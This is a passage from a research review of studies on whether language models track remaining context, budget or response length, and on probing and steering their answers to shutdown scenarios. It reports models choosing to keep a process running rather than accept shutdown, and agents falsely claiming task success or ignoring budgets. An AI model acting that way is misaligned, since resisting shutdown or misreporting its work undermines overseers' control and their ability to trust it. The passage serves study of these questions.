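When a model acts on a wrong estimate of its remaining room, we learn more about what drives its behaviour than when it estimates correctly and finishes just in time. By the time the window is nearly full, the transcript is long, the task is usually well advanced and the correct estimate is low. Any of these could prompt the model to wrap up. If the model wrongly estimates that little room is left and wraps up early, we can separate the effect of the estimate from the effects of a long transcript or a nearly finished task.

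Cognition's fix separated the causes in a similar way. It kept the cap on use at 200,000 tokens but raised the nominal window to a million, and the model's behaviour followed the nominal window. This suggests that the model has a representation that it uses (the fourth of the five tests) but that is inaccurate (the second), since its estimates in the ordinary window were too low. The model did not adjust to Cognition's cap, but this should not count as a further inaccuracy, because the model may have had no evidence that the cap existed.

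All this depends on the model's numbers coming from an estimate. Suppose a model truly has 80,000, then 60,000, then 40,000 tokens left. If it answers 50,000, 30,000 and 10,000, it is always 30,000 too low, but its answers fall as the true number falls. If it answers 10,400 every time, its answers are just as precise but unrelated to how much is left. The recurring figures that Shao and colleagues found make this second case a real possibility, and Cognition published no series of estimates that would rule it out.

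The estimate a model gives when asked may also not be what makes it hurry. The model could produce that estimate on the spot, while its behaviour depends on something else, such as a line in the context that mentions the total. An experiment could test this by holding the actual space left in the context constant, varying the context window size stated in the prompt, and checking whether the model's estimates and its wrapping up shift together from run to run. Cognition's observations are a good reason to run this experiment but can't replace it, because they come from engineering work on a product, without reported sample sizes or controls.

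### Estimating the work that remains

"How much is left?" can also mean how much more the model will use before it chooses to finish, rather than how much more it is allowed to use before something cuts it off. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents how much more they would use, and brought in the limit by letting them declare a task impossible.

The researchers first have an agent work through a task with no budget constraint and record the resources it uses at each turn. Then, for each turn before the last, they show the same model the transcript up to that point and a summary of what it has used so far, and ask it to estimate how much more it will need. The model must give a lower and an upper bound, or say that it can't finish the task within the budget.

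For runs that succeeded, the score at turn *k* is zero if the interval misses the true remaining cost *R*. If the interval contains *R*, the score is

max(0, 1 − (upper bound − lower bound)/*R*)

If the agent actually needed another 1,000 tokens, an interval from 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. An interval from 500 to 900 scores 0 because it excludes 1,000. An interval from 200 to 1,800 also scores 0 because it is too wide to be useful.

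Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true remaining cost on successful runs.

| Environment | Budget | Highest hit rate | Lowest hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes | 2,500 tokens | 46.4% (Opus 4.7) | 8.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
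| Search-R1, finding answers by repeated searches | 3,500 tokens | 36.5% (Sonnet 4.6) | 0% (Qwen3-235B) |
| SWE-bench, fixing reported software faults | 160 turns | 44.3% (GPT-5.2 Instant) | 6.5% (Qwen3-235B) |
| Warehouse, managing stock for a company | Money, time and storage space | 50.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 17.3% (Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B) |

Even the best model in each environment was right only about half the time or less. Models' task success rates correlated only weakly with the quality of their estimates (about 0.35). On Search-R1, for instance, Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, but Sonnet 4.6 gave better intervals.

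The models also underestimated how much more they would need to finish more often than they overestimated it, for every combination of model and environment and at every stage of the run. This is compatible with Cognition's report because the two errors concern different quantities. Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how much room it had left, which makes an agent stop early. The agents in BAGEN underestimated how much work was left, which could make them run into a limit they should have anticipated.

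The models were similarly optimistic about runs that would fail. With 60% of the budget gone, they still judged more than 70% of these runs feasible, and they became sharply more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run. Their earlier judgments were still somewhat useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model declared it impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but would lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

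In that calculation, the researchers' program acts on the estimate, so the result doesn't show whether the model would act on it. The agents did continue runs they later judged hopeless, but they had no budget at the time and so had little reason to stop. This evidence doesn't settle the fourth test.

A simpler explanation for some of the estimates is that the models extrapolate from the spending figures they have just read. If a company has spent $30,000 in 3 of 12 turns, the same rate gives $90,000 for the remaining 9. Lin and colleagues compared the models with this rule on the warehouse task. The models usually predicted storage needs better than the rule, especially early on, but the rule often predicted cost as well as they did. So at least some of the estimates involve more than arithmetic on a number in the prompt.

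These estimates may not be specific to the model's own future, because the model answers after the fact from a transcript, and an outside observer with the same transcript could also make a reasonable guess. A control for the third test would swap the transcripts, so that Opus predicts how much longer Sonnet will take and Sonnet predicts how much longer Opus will take. If each model predicted itself better than it predicted the other, and better than the other predicted it, the estimates would have to draw on more than general knowledge of how long such tasks take.

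Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates. On Sokoban, training on example answers raised its accuracy at judging whether a run was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. Its intervals improved less, containing the true value 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after further training with rewards. Coverage reached 57% on Search-R1 and 79% on the warehouse task after training on those tasks. High accuracy on feasibility can be misleading, because a version of Llama trained on Sokoban got 79% of those judgments right but none of its intervals contained the true value.

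Trained estimators scored only 17 to 36% as high on a different task as on their original one. If training had taught the models to read out a general variable for how much of their run was left, we would expect more of their performance to carry over. It seems more likely that they mostly learned how long a Sokoban puzzle or a search usually takes.

### Training agents to finish within a stated budget

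Other researchers skip the estimate and train agents to stay within a limit. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, in this way. The agents either wrote Python code to carry out requests in simulated apps or moved around a text-based grid. Their budget was a number of steps, tokens or app calls. At every turn, the harness added the total and remaining budget to the text the agent read.

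Before this training, the agents made poor use of the information. With 36 steps available, the larger model completed 37% of the app tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Under token budgets, the larger model kept to the limit in fewer than half of its runs. Agents trained on task success alone still complied poorly, using about the same amount whatever budget the prompt gave them, although the number appeared in their input at every turn. Evidently, information stated plainly in a model's input can have little influence on what the model does.

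Penalties for exceeding the budget changed that. If an agent with a budget of 20 steps succeeds after 25, one of the simplest rewards, which Lamb and colleagues call Gate, gives it 0, the same as for failing. A stricter one, Gate-Neg, gives it −1, so failing after 18 steps scores higher than succeeding after 25. Agents trained with the better penalties stayed within budget more often and also succeeded within budget more often. Three of the trained agents also learned to combine more app calls into each step when they had fewer steps. In runs that stayed within budget, they made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32.

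The improvement carried over to budgets not used in training, to harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, and to a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. But Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each type of budget, so we don't know whether an agent that learned to stay within a step limit would also stay within a token limit. The answer matters for the fifth test, which requires the same representation to respond to differently worded limits.

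The source of the agent's information is clearer here than in any of the other studies, because the agent reads its remaining budget as a number. Changing the number changes the agent's behaviour, so the agent uses it. It is less clear what the number represents to the agent. Under most of the rewards, the agent could continue after its budget reached zero during training, running a negative balance and receiving a lower reward afterwards. It could therefore learn to treat the budget as a measure of the penalty for further steps, without representing that its run was about to stop.

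One of the methods did end the run at the limit, which makes it a rough test of the previous section's idea that token limits in reinforcement learning might teach a model about imposed endings. On average, it fell 7.6 percentage points short of the best method, compared with 3.3 for Gate, which uses penalties without a cutoff. Lamb and colleagues attribute the worse result to a gap in the training data. If the run stops at the limit, there is no record of what the agent would have done beyond it, so training can't discourage those actions.

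Gate-Neg carries a risk for anyone who wants neutral agents. An agent that came to treat its budget as the time of its shutdown would have learned to prefer a short failure to a longer success, which POST forbids. To be both punctual and neutral, an agent would have to distinguish a task budget from a shutdown, and training on budgets alone might not teach it to do so.

### Finishing a task without ending the run

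An agent can complete its task and still fail to stop. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Done, But Not Sure*, using simulated houses where an agent must find objects, switch things on or move items. The agent sees the house only through a first-person camera and gets no confirmation that an action has worked. To end the episode, it must submit a report, such as "success", "fail", or "on" for a lamp it was asked to check. Otherwise the episode continues until the agent reaches its limit of 5 to 40 steps, depending on the task, or makes too many invalid moves.

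The system prompt that Chen and colleagues print doesn't state how many steps the agent has. If the agent runs out of steps, we can therefore learn little from its failure about whether it could track an imposed ending that it had evidence of. The experiment does test the chosen ending, meaning whether the agent ends the run when its task is done.

Chen and colleagues scored the state of the house separately from the model's report. They ran 20 models on 1,000 episodes each and found that the two scores could differ a lot. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of episodes, and both reached it and reported correctly in 37.1%. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost as often, in 39.9% of episodes, but both reached it and reported correctly in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it never submitted a report, and mostly kept walking around the house until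 its steps ran out. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in only four episodes.

Other models erred in the opposite direction. In 69.9% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4 submitted a report that didn't match the state of the house. For the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal. They point out that such an agent may have misjudged the situation, or may use the report as a default way to end the run. In the second case, the decision to stop would have little to do with any representation of how far along the agent was.

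Some failures have simpler explanations. The robotics model RoboBrain2.5-4B scored zero on all the episodes that asked about an object's state, even though it had the object in view in 94.4% of them, because it only reported "success" or "fail" when the answer had to be something like "on" or "open".

When agents reported correctly, they did so within one or two steps of reaching the goal, on average. This suggests that their usual problem was failing to register completion or failing to act on it, rather than being slow to report. To check whether the agents were just getting stuck on the way, Chen and colleagues told them when something blocked their path or an object was out of reach. With this feedback, Claude Sonnet 4's average run grew from 6.8 to 10.8 steps and its false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting. InternVL bumped into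 things less but still failed to report about as often.

A probe of hidden states meant to detect a model's choice to stop could instead detect that the task is done. In ordinary successful runs, the two usually happen at nearly the same moment, so a probe trained on those runs could pick up either one. Runs like InternVL's, in which the task is done for many steps but the model is never about to stop, would show which one the probe detects.

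## Probes of response length: hidden states encode how much the model has left to say

Language models are poor at saying how long their own answers will be, but their hidden states contain a much better estimate. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked several models to state the length of an answer in tokens before writing it. The stated lengths had little or no correlation with the real ones. The researchers then trained small neural networks to predict the length from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. These predictions followed the real lengths closely. On prompts from a different collection, the predictions were less accurate but still correlated with the real lengths.

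This signal was stronger in chat models than in the base models they came from, which have only learned to continue text. Training a model to answer as an assistant therefore seems to strengthen the signal. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the models use the information.

To find out whether anything in the model tracks the end of a response as it approaches, researchers have to estimate the remaining length throughout the response, rather than only once at the end of the prompt.

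### Estimating the tokens that remain

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, did this with linear probes. They had models write complete responses and recorded the hidden states at every token. If a response is *T* tokens long, including the end-of-sequence token, the number remaining after token *t* is

*r*ₜ = *T* − *t*

This reaches zero when the model emits the end-of-sequence token.

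The first of two probes, the Completion Length Probe, takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and estimates *T*. The second, the Remaining Count Probe, takes the hidden state at any token of the response and estimates *r*ₜ. It doesn't get *t* as an input, so its estimate doesn't have to fall by one at each step.

Merzouk and colleagues compared the Remaining Count Probe with two simpler predictors. The constant median always predicts the dataset's median remaining count. The countdown starts from the Completion Length Probe's estimate and subtracts one for each token the model generates.

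They illustrate the difference with a four-token answer, whose true remaining counts are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the estimate at the end of the prompt is 5 too high, the countdown gives 9, 8, 7 and 6, so it stays 5 too high throughout. A Remaining Count Probe that gives 6, 3, 4 and 1 is off by only 1 token on average, even though its estimate rises from 3 to 4. The countdown is the more demanding comparison, because a probe can beat it only if the hidden states gain new information about length while the model is writing.

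The experiments covered seven datasets and three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In two of the datasets, the task is to count up or down. The table shows the average error in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, over all positions in its responses.

| Dataset | Constant median | Countdown | Remaining Count Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up to a number | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down from a number | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
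| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH, competition maths | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts, long reasoning problems | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

Merzouk and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and dataset across the three models. The Remaining Count Probe beat the constant median in all of them. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, came within a token of it in two and did worse in five. For Llama's answers to multiple-choice questions, for instance, reading the hidden states again at every token was no better than counting down from the first estimate.

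On GSM8K, where Llama's responses average about 227 tokens, an error of 36.6 tokens is good but far from exact. The countdown, which subtracts the number of tokens so far from an initial estimate, achieves more than three-quarters of the same improvement over the constant median. The rest of the improvement is the evidence that the hidden states revise the initial estimate during the response.

Merzouk and colleagues also ran a control of the kind that Hewitt and Liang proposed. They shuffled the remaining-token counts within each response and trained a probe on the shuffled counts. This probe can still learn which responses are long, but not how far along the model is in any of them. Its error on GSM8K was 67.6 tokens, barely better than always predicting the median, while a probe trained on the true counts in the same run had an error of 34.5. So the probe's success depends on tracking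 progress through the response.

### The count of tokens already written

Counting down to the end of a response requires the number of tokens written so far, and models' hidden states do seem to encode it. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had models summarise single sentences and trained a small neural network to predict from the hidden states how many tokens of the summary the model had produced. They got the best results from the second layer's attention, the component that brings in information from earlier tokens. In Llama-2-7B, its output explained 95% of the variation in the count with an ordinary prompt and 99% when the prompt specified a length.

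So models may encode a count that they can't output, which would help explain the poor answers Shao and colleagues got. But Moon and colleagues worked with one-sentence summaries, and a count that is accurate over a few dozen tokens may be useless over 12,000.

A model can use such a count to stop at the requested length without representing how much remains. If the prompt asks for 12 tokens, it only has to stop when the count reaches 12. Moon and colleagues found some evidence of this by multiplying the hidden units most closely related to the count by positive or negative factors while the model wrote. When the prompt gave detailed length information, positive factors made the summaries shorter and negative factors made them longer, as we'd expect if a higher count makes the model stop earlier. With less detailed prompts, positive factors didn't shorten the summaries.

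Probes can detect the count so far at earlier layers than the planned length. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to predict the length of a response from its first token, when the length is only planned, and from its last, when the response is complete. Probes on the last token were accurate from the second layer onwards, but those on the first token gave almost no accurate predictions until about the tenth layer. Merzouk and colleagues similarly found that the error of their Remaining Count Probe decreased mostly across the middle third of another Qwen model's layers. These models therefore probably compute the remaining count from the meaning of the text, rather than as a by-product of tracking word order.

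### What the first estimate could be based on

Even before the response begins, the Completion Length Probe predicts its length more accurately than a baseline that always guesses the median. On the five natural-language datasets, the probe's error is between 0.57 and 0.88 times the baseline's. For Llama on GSM8K, the probe's error is 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for the baseline.

No predictor that sees only the prompt could reduce this error to zero, because the same prompt produces responses of different lengths. Merzouk and colleagues measured this variation by having Llama answer each GSM8K problem ten times. The lengths varied by 30 to 35 tokens around their median, depending on the method of calculation. By the larger figure, the probe achieves 69% of the improvement possible from the prompt alone.

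Some of that improvement doesn't require the hidden states. A simple regression on the prompt's length and words had an error of 50.5 tokens, achieving about half of the probe's gain over the median. Longer word problems tend to need longer solutions, so the length of the prompt helps predict the length of the response.

In ordinary chat, the type of response is a good predictor of its length. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, used only the first-token probabilities of small models to distinguish refusals, greetings and replies to thanks from substantive answers with over 99% accuracy. The type can be detectable even earlier. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on the hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would refuse a request. The probes' high-confidence predictions were correct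 more than 90% of the time. Refusals are usually short, so a probe that detects a coming refusal will predict length fairly well, even if the model does not represent length.

This explanation could account for part of what Dong and colleagues found with mixed chat prompts. It is less plausible for GSM8K, where nearly every response is a worked solution to a maths problem and the probe has to distinguish long solutions from short ones.

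Servers that run models for many users at once work better if they can put short requests ahead of long ones, which requires predicting response length. *OUTLETS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of predicting length before the response starts. On conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, a small neural network given Llama's hidden states was off by 85 tokens on average. BERT, a separate and much smaller language model given only the prompt, was off by 133. Asking Llama for an estimate gave an error of 283 tokens, which is worse than always guessing the average length.

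The gap between 85 and 133 might exist because Llama's hidden states contain information about how Llama tends to respond that other models lack, or just because Llama represents the prompts better than BERT does. A fairer comparison would use another model of Llama's size to predict the length of Llama's answers from the same prompts.

The system that Wen and colleagues propose predicts length more accurately still, especially once the response is under way, when its error is 68 tokens, compared with 90 for the network that reads Llama's hidden states. It uses a draft decoder, a small network that some servers run beside the main model to guess several tokens ahead. When its predictions set the order of requests on a busy server, the slowest 1% of short requests took at least 39 seconds, down from 60. These gains are weaker evidence about the main model, because Wen and colleagues trained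 the draft decoder to predict length, and it may compute information that Llama's hidden states don't make explicit.

### Does the estimate change when the plan changes?

If a model detects a mistake in its working, it has more left to write. An estimate of the remaining length should rise at that point, whereas a countdown can only fall.

Merzouk and colleagues looked for such jumps at the word "Wait". They used the smaller Qwen3-4B because stronger models rarely make mistakes on GSM8K and Llama never wrote the word in its test responses. Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" 55 times in 1,287 responses. At those tokens, the probe's estimate of the remaining length increased by an average of 73 tokens, and it increased in 95% of cases. At comparable positions in other responses, the estimate fell by an average of 0.7 tokens, close to the one token per step by which a perfect estimate would fall. "Wait"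 had the largest average increase of the nearly 8,000 different tokens in the responses.

In one response, the model had just given an age as its answer, and the probe's estimate of the remaining length had fallen to 71 tokens. At "Wait", the estimate rose to 277, while the true figure was 802. The estimate moved in the right direction but was still far too low. Poor accuracy is typical of the 55 cases, nearly all of which come from the quarter of responses on which the probe was least accurate.

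Merzouk and colleagues also raise a more mundane explanation. "Wait" tends to come before long stretches of text, so the probe could have learned to add about 70 tokens to its estimate whenever that word appears, whether or not the model has detected a mistake. They tested no other retraction word. One could test this explanation by putting "Wait" where it implies no extra work, such as in a quoted sentence about a bus stop. If the estimate jumps there too, the probe is responding to the word rather than to a detected mistake.

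### From one kind of text to another

A probe that has learned the typical lengths in one dataset should do badly on another. Merzouk and colleagues trained the Remaining Count Probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. A probe succeeded if it beat a baseline that always predicted the new dataset's median. Probes trained on natural-language datasets succeeded in 29 of 44 cases, compared with 2 of 28 for probes trained on the two counting datasets. Both of those successes came from training on counting up and testing on counting down.

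When a model counts down to zero, the number it has just written determines how much is left, so a probe can get an error of only 4 tokens by detecting the size of that number. When the model counts up, the same number shows how much it has already done. The probe trained on counting down had an error of 184 tokens on counting up, worse than the 118 from always predicting the median, which is what we would expect if it had been relying on the size of the number. High accuracy on a single task is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found a variable for remaining length.

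The natural-language results are more encouraging but uneven. On Llama, a probe trained on GSM8K did better on multiple-choice questions than a baseline that always predicts the median, but it failed on long reasoning problems. GSM8K was also the hardest dataset to transfer to, with two successes in six attempts. Some direction in the hidden states appears to track remaining length across different kinds of text, mixed with features specific to each kind.

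### Steering the length of a response

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the model's behavior by adding it to Llama's hidden states while the model solved 1,319 GSM8K problems. At layer 24, steering shortened responses to 0.65 times their usual length at one end of the chosen range and lengthened them to 1.21 times at the other, with length rising steadily with steering strength in between. The text remained fairly natural, judging by the probability the unsteered model assigned to it, but the researchers didn't check whether the solutions were still correct.

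Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24, and the range, after trying three layers. Steering at the other two gave erratic results. At layer 16, a modest push towards longer responses made 67% of them hit the token limit, while a push of the same size at layer 8 made responses shorter. Length evidently reacts to many kinds of disturbance, but they didn't also steer with random directions of the same size, so we can't say how much of the effect at layer 24 is specific to the direction they found.

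Steering also doesn't fully satisfy the fourth test. It shows that pushing on this direction changes the model's output, but the model might not use the direction in normal operation. To find out, researchers would have to remove the natural variation along it and see whether the model still finishes at the right point. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't done this, so they avoid calling the estimate a plan.

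Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering and mark its end with a special token. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the reasoning began could predict the reasoning's length, with correlations above 0.8 for models of various sizes.

For steering, they used a different direction. Their maths problems had five difficulty levels, and they subtracted the average hidden state for the easiest level from the average for each of the others. The four vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction and were longer for harder problems. Adding a small multiple of their average made the models reason for longer, and subtracting it made them reason less and usually get more problems wrong. The vector does this by changing the model's score for the token that ends the reasoning.

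That links a direction in the hidden states to the model's own stopping signal, which Merzouk and colleagues don't do for their probe. But since the vector comes from a contrast between easy and hard problems, it may represent difficulty. A model that represents a problem as harder will work on it for longer, without having decided on a number of tokens. Steering also left the length of the final answer unchanged, so whatever the vector represents, it controls when one phase of the response ends, and the model keeps writing after that.

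A model can also have information about length and make little use of it. Zhang and colleagues trained models to count the words in their own responses, then tested how well they kept to a requested length. The training barely changed their scores, which went from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. When they then rewarded the models for hitting the requested length, the models that had learned to count ended up about 4 points ahead, on average, of models that had received only the rewards. Training on both at once worked better still. Models seem to start relying on length information when training makes it useful, which fits Lamb and colleagues' finding that agents largely ignored their stated budgets until they incurred penalties for overspending.

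### Responses that never finished

Merzouk and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens and excluded every response that reached the cap. For Llama, this removed at most 0.5% of responses on GSM8K and the counting tasks, and about 15% on competition maths. On the long reasoning problems, it removed 31% of the test responses and 37.5% of the training responses. The exclusion is sound because the full length *T* of a truncated response is unknown, so *r*ₜ cannot be calculated. Wen and colleagues excluded responses of more than 2,048 tokens for the same reason.

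As a result, these probes learned from chosen endings only.

Suppose that Llama is working on a long proof under the 1,024-token limit. At token 1,000, the probe reads 300 tokens remaining. The software will stop the model after another 24. If someone removed the limit and Llama finished the proof at token 1,300, the probe would turn out to have been exactly right about how much the model had left to say. As an estimate of how long the response would actually continue under the limit, it was wrong by 276 tokens. The number of tokens the model will really produce is the smaller of two quantities:

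min(tokens left to say, tokens left before the cutoff) = min(300, 24) = 24

The probe is meant to estimate the first quantity. Lowering the limit to 1,010 would change the second but not the hidden states at token 1,000, because the prompts don't mention a limit.

For this reason, the results don't count against the models on the second test, which concerns imposed endings that the model had some evidence of. Merzouk and colleagues say that their results don't address whether a model can tell that its response will overrun.

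Excluding the cut-off responses can also bias such a probe near the limit. Since no response in the training data was longer than 1,024 tokens, no training example had more than 24 tokens remaining at token 1,000. If the hidden states indicate position, the probe may have learned to give low estimates there. In the case above, it could then estimate 20 tokens instead of 300, which would look like evidence that the model anticipated the cutoff, even though the low estimate came from how the researchers selected the responses. Training the probe on responses written with a much higher limit and imposing the cutoff only in the test avoids this problem.

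A proper test of imposed endings would put the limit in the prompt. Researchers could give a model the same partly written proof twice, once with a note that the system will cut it off at 1,024 tokens and once with a limit of 4,096. If the probe's estimate falls from 300 to 20 under the tighter limit, the model may have decided to wrap up, which is again a chosen ending. The informative cases are those in which the model would still write the full 300 tokens if nobody enforced the limit. Lamb and colleagues' results suggest that such cases would be easy to find. If the hidden states in those cases still reflected how near the cutoff was, they would contain information that length probes haven't yet shown. Researchers would then need to rule out that the states merely reflected the number in the prompt, for example by announcing the cutoff as a time of day or as an operator's plan to restart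 the server.

Wen and colleagues say they haven't tested custom stopping conditions. This is a minor gap for a server, because the software has the limit and can apply it to any prediction. But a prediction good enough for scheduling may be no evidence of what the model anticipates.

POST concerns only how much room the model has left, but a neutral agent could use both that and how much it has left to say. If it had 300 tokens left to say but room for only 24, it could skip to its conclusion without trying to get the limit raised.

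### Against the five tests

The length probes do well on the first test if that test concerns the end of a response. A linear probe can estimate how near that end is, and on GSM8K its estimates are better than those based on the words of the prompt, the typical length or a countdown. The result was even clearer for Qwen3-32B than for Llama, with an error of 33 tokens against 86 for always guessing the median, so the signal isn't confined to small models. Nobody has published the same measurement for current frontier models or for agents that make hundreds of tool calls in a run. In such a run, the model emits an end-of-sequence token after every tool request, so a length probe would mostly track the end of the current message.

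The evidence on stability, the fifth test, covers different subjects but not different roles. The transfer results come from maths, trivia and exam questions, all answered by a model acting as a helpful assistant or a helpful maths tutor. It would take little effort to give the same problems to a model playing a laconic sailor and a long-winded professor. If the probe has found a general variable for length, it should predict shorter answers from the sailor.

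The third test is whether the representation is about the model itself. The experiments can't show this, because every response came from the model whose hidden states the researchers were reading. To check, they could paste half of another model's solution into a user's message and apply the probe to those tokens, which the model isn't writing. If the probe still estimates how much of the solution is missing, it is detecting a general representation of where texts like this one end. That seems quite likely, since base models learn to predict other people's text, including where it stops, and Dong and colleagues found a weaker version of the signal in base models too.

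## Probes and steering aimed at shutdown itself

The length probes came from prompts about subjects such as maths and trivia, which did not involve shutdown. Researchers can also describe a shutdown in the prompt and look for hidden states that respond to it. The most direct study of this kind is *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026). Davaripour tried to detect shutdown scenarios from the hidden states of a very small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, and then to change how the model answered them.

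### Detecting a shutdown scenario

The model reads a short scenario and chooses between two answers, A and B. In a shutdown scenario, one answer (STOP) accepts the shutdown and the other (KEEP) leaves the process running. Davaripour measures the model's preference from its next-token probabilities, so the model never writes out a response and no process stops.

The scenarios fall into four classes of equal size. The process due to shut down is the one answering the question in SELF scenarios and a different one in OTHER scenarios. NONTERMINATION and ORDINARY scenarios are controls without a shutdown. The dataset has 240 scenarios for training, 80 for validation and 192 held out for the final test. The held-out scenarios come from different families than the training ones, which cover topics such as retirement, loss of power, erasure and execution limits. This makes the test harder than one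 on reshuffled examples, but nobody independently checked the labels.

The detector uses 50 numbers from layers 6, 10 and 18 of the model. Thirty-two summarise the main ways the hidden states vary between scenarios. The other 18 come from the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026 for finding representations that a model is positioned to put into words. The lens scores six concepts at each layer: survival, shutdown, continuation, termination, end and stop. A set of decision trees combines the 50 numbers into a probability that the scenario involves a shutdown.

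On the held-out scenarios, the detector found 72 of the 96 shutdowns (75% recall) and raised 8 false alarms on the 96 controls, so 90% of its detections were correct. That is decent evidence that the hidden states carry information about shutdown as a topic. It isn't evidence that they carry information about the model's own ending, because Davaripour trained the detector to treat SELF and OTHER scenarios as the same thing. On the held-out set it caught 38 of the 48 shutdowns of another process, and only 34 of the 48 in which the model's own process was due to stop. (On the validation set, the difference went the other way.)

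Davaripour doesn't compare the detector with one that uses only the words of the scenario, so even the evidence about the topic has a gap. Stories about erasing or retiring a process probably share vocabulary that arithmetic questions lack, and a simple word counter might do nearly as well.

A more basic problem is that the detector can't have tracked the run's real ending, because only the ending described in the text varied. Every run ended after the model had computed its probabilities for a single token, whether the text was about adding two numbers or permanent erasure. However, a larger model might separate its own shutdown from another process's much more clearly than this one does, so the conclusion may not extend to larger models.

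### Pushing the answer from KEEP to STOP

For steering, Davaripour used a direction that comes from the model's answer scores:

*g* = ∇ₕ (*z*_KEEP − *z*_STOP)

Here *h* is the tenth-layer hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and each *z* is the score that the model converts into a probability for that answer. The gradient *g* is the direction in which a small change to *h* raises the KEEP score fastest relative to the STOP score. Davaripour averages *g* over 24 training scenarios, half SELF and half OTHER, and scales the result to length 1 to get the steering direction *v*. Davaripour then subtracts a multiple of *v* from *h* to push the model towards STOP. At the strongest setting, the subtracted vector is a fifth as long as *h*.

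The procedure steers only if the detector detects a shutdown and the model's answer is KEEP. It then tries five strengths, from weakest to strongest, and uses the first that changes the answer to STOP without greatly reducing the combined probability of A and B. If none works, it leaves the original answer unchanged.

Steering rarely changed the model's answer. The model answered each of the 72 held-out shutdown scenarios that the detector found twice, with the options in both orders, giving 144 answers. Without steering, it preferred KEEP in 84 of these, and steering switched two of them to STOP. In both scenarios, the model had already chosen STOP when the options came in the other order. Across all the held-out shutdown scenarios, steering raised the share of STOP answers from 39.6% to 40.6%.

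No answers to the control questions changed. But the procedure accepts only a change from KEEP to STOP, and the control questions don't use those answers, so this result may be due more to the acceptance rule than to the precision of the steering direction.

Even a much larger effect would not establish what *v* means, because one can compute a gradient like this for any pair of answers, including "tea" and "coffee". The gradient shows how to push the model towards one answer, but not what the model represents along that direction. Davaripour also notes that a fair comparison would give another steering method the same five attempts at each answer.

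### The four changed answers

Steering also changed two answers in the validation set, bringing the total to four, and all four concerned the model's own shutdown. This is the only result in the study that might suggest that the model represents its own ending. The table gives the counts for the shutdowns that the detector found, with validation and held-out scenarios combined.

| Whose shutdown | Answers given | KEEP before steering | Changed to STOP |
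|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 106 | 53 | 4 |
| Another process's | 106 | 70 | 0 |

If the four changes had fallen at random among the 123 KEEP answers, the chance of all four landing on the model's own shutdown would be

(53 × 52 × 51 × 50) / (123 × 122 × 121 × 120) ≈ 0.03

That is low enough to be interesting, but the pattern rests on only four answers, and nobody had predicted it. It also has a fairly ordinary explanation, which is that a weak push mostly changes answers that were already close to changing, whatever they are about. All four changes happened in scenarios where swapping the options was enough to change the model's answer, so the model was probably close to indifferent. Based on the table, such scenarios may be more common for its own shutdown, where it chose KEEP half the time, than for another process's shutdown, where it chose KEEP two-thirds of the time.

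The gap between 53 and 70 is arguably more informative than the four changes because it is based on many more answers. Before any steering, the model was less inclined to keep itself running than to keep another process running, the opposite of what we would expect from a self-preservation drive. The gap shows at most that the model's answers depend on which process the text describes. Differences in wording between the two classes could also explain the gap.

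Davaripour suggests fitting separate directions for SELF and OTHER. If a direction fitted on the model's own shutdown changed many answers about that shutdown but few about matched shutdowns of another process, that would be much better evidence than the present results.

### Earlier steering of "survival instinct"

Researchers have steered models' answers about shutdown since at least 2023, when Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues published *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. "Survival instinct" was one of seven behaviours they tried to steer, using multiple-choice questions written by people at Anthropic. They gave the model each question twice, ending once with the letter of the survival-seeking answer and once with the letter of the other answer. They then averaged the difference between the two hidden states across all the questions and used that average to steer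 the model.

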